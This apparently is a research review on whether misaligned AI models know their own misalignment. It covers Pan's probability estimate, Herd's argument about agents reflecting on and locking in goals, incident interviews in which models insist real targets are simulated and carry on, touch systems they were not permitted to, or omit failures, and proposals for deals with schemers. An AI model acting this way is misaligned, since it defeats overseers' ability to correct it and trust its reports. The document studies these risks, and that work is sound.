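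Nobody has observed this whole sequence, but Anthropic has evidence for one step. It built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. So a habit of cheating can lead to much more serious misbehavior, at least when training strongly encourages the cheating.

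### An estimate of 4.5%

Pan also makes a rough guess at how many misaligned AIs in the near future will know less about their own goals than people do. Three conditions have to hold.

| Condition | Probability | Why it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can't learn its values by introspection | 25% | Developers may not train models to introspect, or may train them not to |
| It can't infer them from its past behaviour or by imagining future situations | 30% | Models' philosophical reasoning lags behind their coding, and developers may limit their time to reflect |
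| It can't discover them by experimenting on itself, but people can | 60% | Developers can deny it the means to run such experiments |

Multiplying these gives

0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045

or 4.5%. This is correct if the conditions are independent, or if each probability already assumes that the conditions above it hold, but Pan doesn't say that they do. Without either assumption, the answer could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. It can't exceed 25%, because all three conditions can't hold together more often than the least likely one does. It would be 25% if the other two held whenever the first did, and zero if the first two never held together.

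The first two conditions probably tend to occur together, since an AI that is bad at modelling itself might fail in both ways. If 70% of the AIs that can't introspect also can't reflect well, and the third condition holds for 80% of those, the combined probability would be 14%. But the third condition may be less likely when the first two hold because, as Pan notes, goals that are too hard for an AI to research in itself are probably hard for people to research too.

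The figure is also a share of misaligned AIs, not of all AIs, and the third condition excludes misalignment that nobody discovers. If the first two conditions are independent, 7.5% of misaligned AIs would meet both. That includes the 3% of misaligned AIs that would fail the third condition, because they would either discover their misalignment by experimenting on themselves or remain ignorant of it along with everyone else.

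The definition of misalignment matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Pan's definition requires an AI to pursue its goals coherently across contexts. One reader suggested also counting models that pursue a bad goal only in certain contexts, since a character that understands itself well may still be unable to foresee every other character the same network could produce. Pan agreed that this broader definition would make unknowing misalignment more plausible. It already seems common for models to be unaware of lesser faults, such as using forbidden tools.

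### What a model might conclude about itself

An AI could also learn about its values without being told. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, argues that a capable agent will probably examine its own goals eventually, because an agent that misunderstands a goal is more likely to fail at it.

Herd imagines a well-behaved agent, somewhat more capable than those of 2025, evaluating a product. After sorting the customer reviews, it asks itself what the sorting was for, and the answer is the task a user gave it. It may then ask why it does what users ask. That answer is only implicit in its weights, so the agent has to work it out.

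An AI agent that reflects on its values might conclude that it wants to be helpful as its makers intended. Or it might decide that "helpfulness" just means following whatever text came earlier, even if no human is involved, or that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe. Strange conclusions become more likely if the agent considers how its values would apply if it ran the world, since its training covered nothing like that. Some of these conclusions would be new interpretations rather than discoveries of values it already had.

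An agent with a long-term memory could then make its conclusion permanent. If it realised that changing its mind later might defeat its goals, it would have a reason to settle its priorities and record them. Herd once hoped that this would preserve good goals, but now expects that an agent would first examine which goals were really its own, and that this examination could go wrong.

One reader objected that being able to examine a goal doesn't mean being able to change it. People can think about why they get thirsty, but they can't decide to stop being thirsty, and developers have put an enormous amount of computation into making models follow instructions. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that a model could argue itself out of its values. But the reader accepted that a model might creatively misinterpret its instructions, which is much of what Herd worries about.

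Whether a model endorses or corrects a bad value probably depends on which of its other values guide the judgement. Suppose a model discovers that it tends to leave failures out of its reports. If a commitment to honesty mostly guides its reasoning, it will see this as a fault, but if a drive to look successful does, it will find reasons to carry on. Greater intelligence would help it do either. Even a model that sees the fault needs some way to correct it, such as telling its developers, because it usually can't change its own weights.

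Anthropic's interviews with the models from its incidents include small examples of both outcomes. An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, had tested whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When researchers suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it always conceded this at least in part, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind about whether the internet was real. In cases where Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm, researchers asked it why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled back in 7% of these cases, and in 56% it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated.

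Those were different questions about different transcripts, and they concerned a task rather than a lasting value. Still, confronting a model with its own reasoning can evidently lead it either to correct itself or to make a firmer excuse. Even a good answer may not change what the model does. The research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those cases it carried on with its task, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

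Herd found no experiments that directly tested what happens when models reason at length about their goals. In one long session, Claude Opus 4.1 needed a lot of prodding to explore the subject in depth, but it raised, more or less unprompted, the idea of protecting its values from later change. Herd proposes getting many models to reason this way and measuring whether their stated goals and behaviour change.

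### Whether to tell a model about its flaws

Developers can influence how much a model knows about its misalignment. According to Pan, they could describe the problem and the evidence for it in the system prompt, train the model to introspect, or let it see records of what other copies have done. They could also withhold those records and interrupt its attempts to reflect. Pan promised a further post weighing these options but had not published it by September 2026. No AI company seems to have published a general policy on whether to tell models about their misalignment.

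A model that knows about a flaw could report it more accurately, help developers study it, and perhaps work against it. There is little reason to hide ordinary flaws from the model. Learning that it skips difficult steps, for example, does not give it a new aim. The main problem is that telling it may not help much. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 written instructions to overcome its bias towards stopping early, and it often ignored them. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder.

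Anthropic's remedies are mainly better training, monitoring and isolation, which don't depend on the model understanding its flaws. For example, Anthropic gives models impossible tasks and rewards them for accepting failure. It left early versions of these exercises out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, but now considers the omission a mistake. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8.

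There is more reason to be cautious about telling a model of its misalignment when the flaw is a coherent goal that people would have to stop. Pan warns that telling an AI about such a goal could lead it to pursue the goal more consistently. An AI that is pretending to be aligned also has a reason to do useful work, which it could lose once both sides know the truth. The evidence needed to convince the AI might also show it how its overseers had caught it. Training a model on descriptions of its bad values could strengthen them, since copies of GPT-4.1 became misaligned after training on what a misaligned version had said about itself. A note in a prompt is easier to undo, and Pan suggests first trying a conversation with a few isolated copies.

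Honesty could also make bargaining possible. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate while they are still too weak to have much chance of taking over. An AI that doesn't know it is misaligned has nothing to reveal, so developers would have to inform it first or pay for something else, such as useful work. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (Pan, 2026) argues that some simple deals don't require the AI to have coherent values. The AI only has to behave better when people make an offer and respond to whether they keep their word. Developers could tell every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that a model could consider an offer without revealing whether it is.

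The AI would also have to believe the offer. Developers can train false beliefs into a model and invent the situations it sees, and they often do both to test it, so it has good reason to suspect another test. Pan therefore favours payments that the AI can verify and nobody can take back, with policies of honesty towards AIs as a further safeguard. A model would have the same reason to doubt a warning that it is misaligned. If developers want it to believe such a warning one day, they may have to limit how much they deceive it now, though some of their best tests for hidden values depend on deception.
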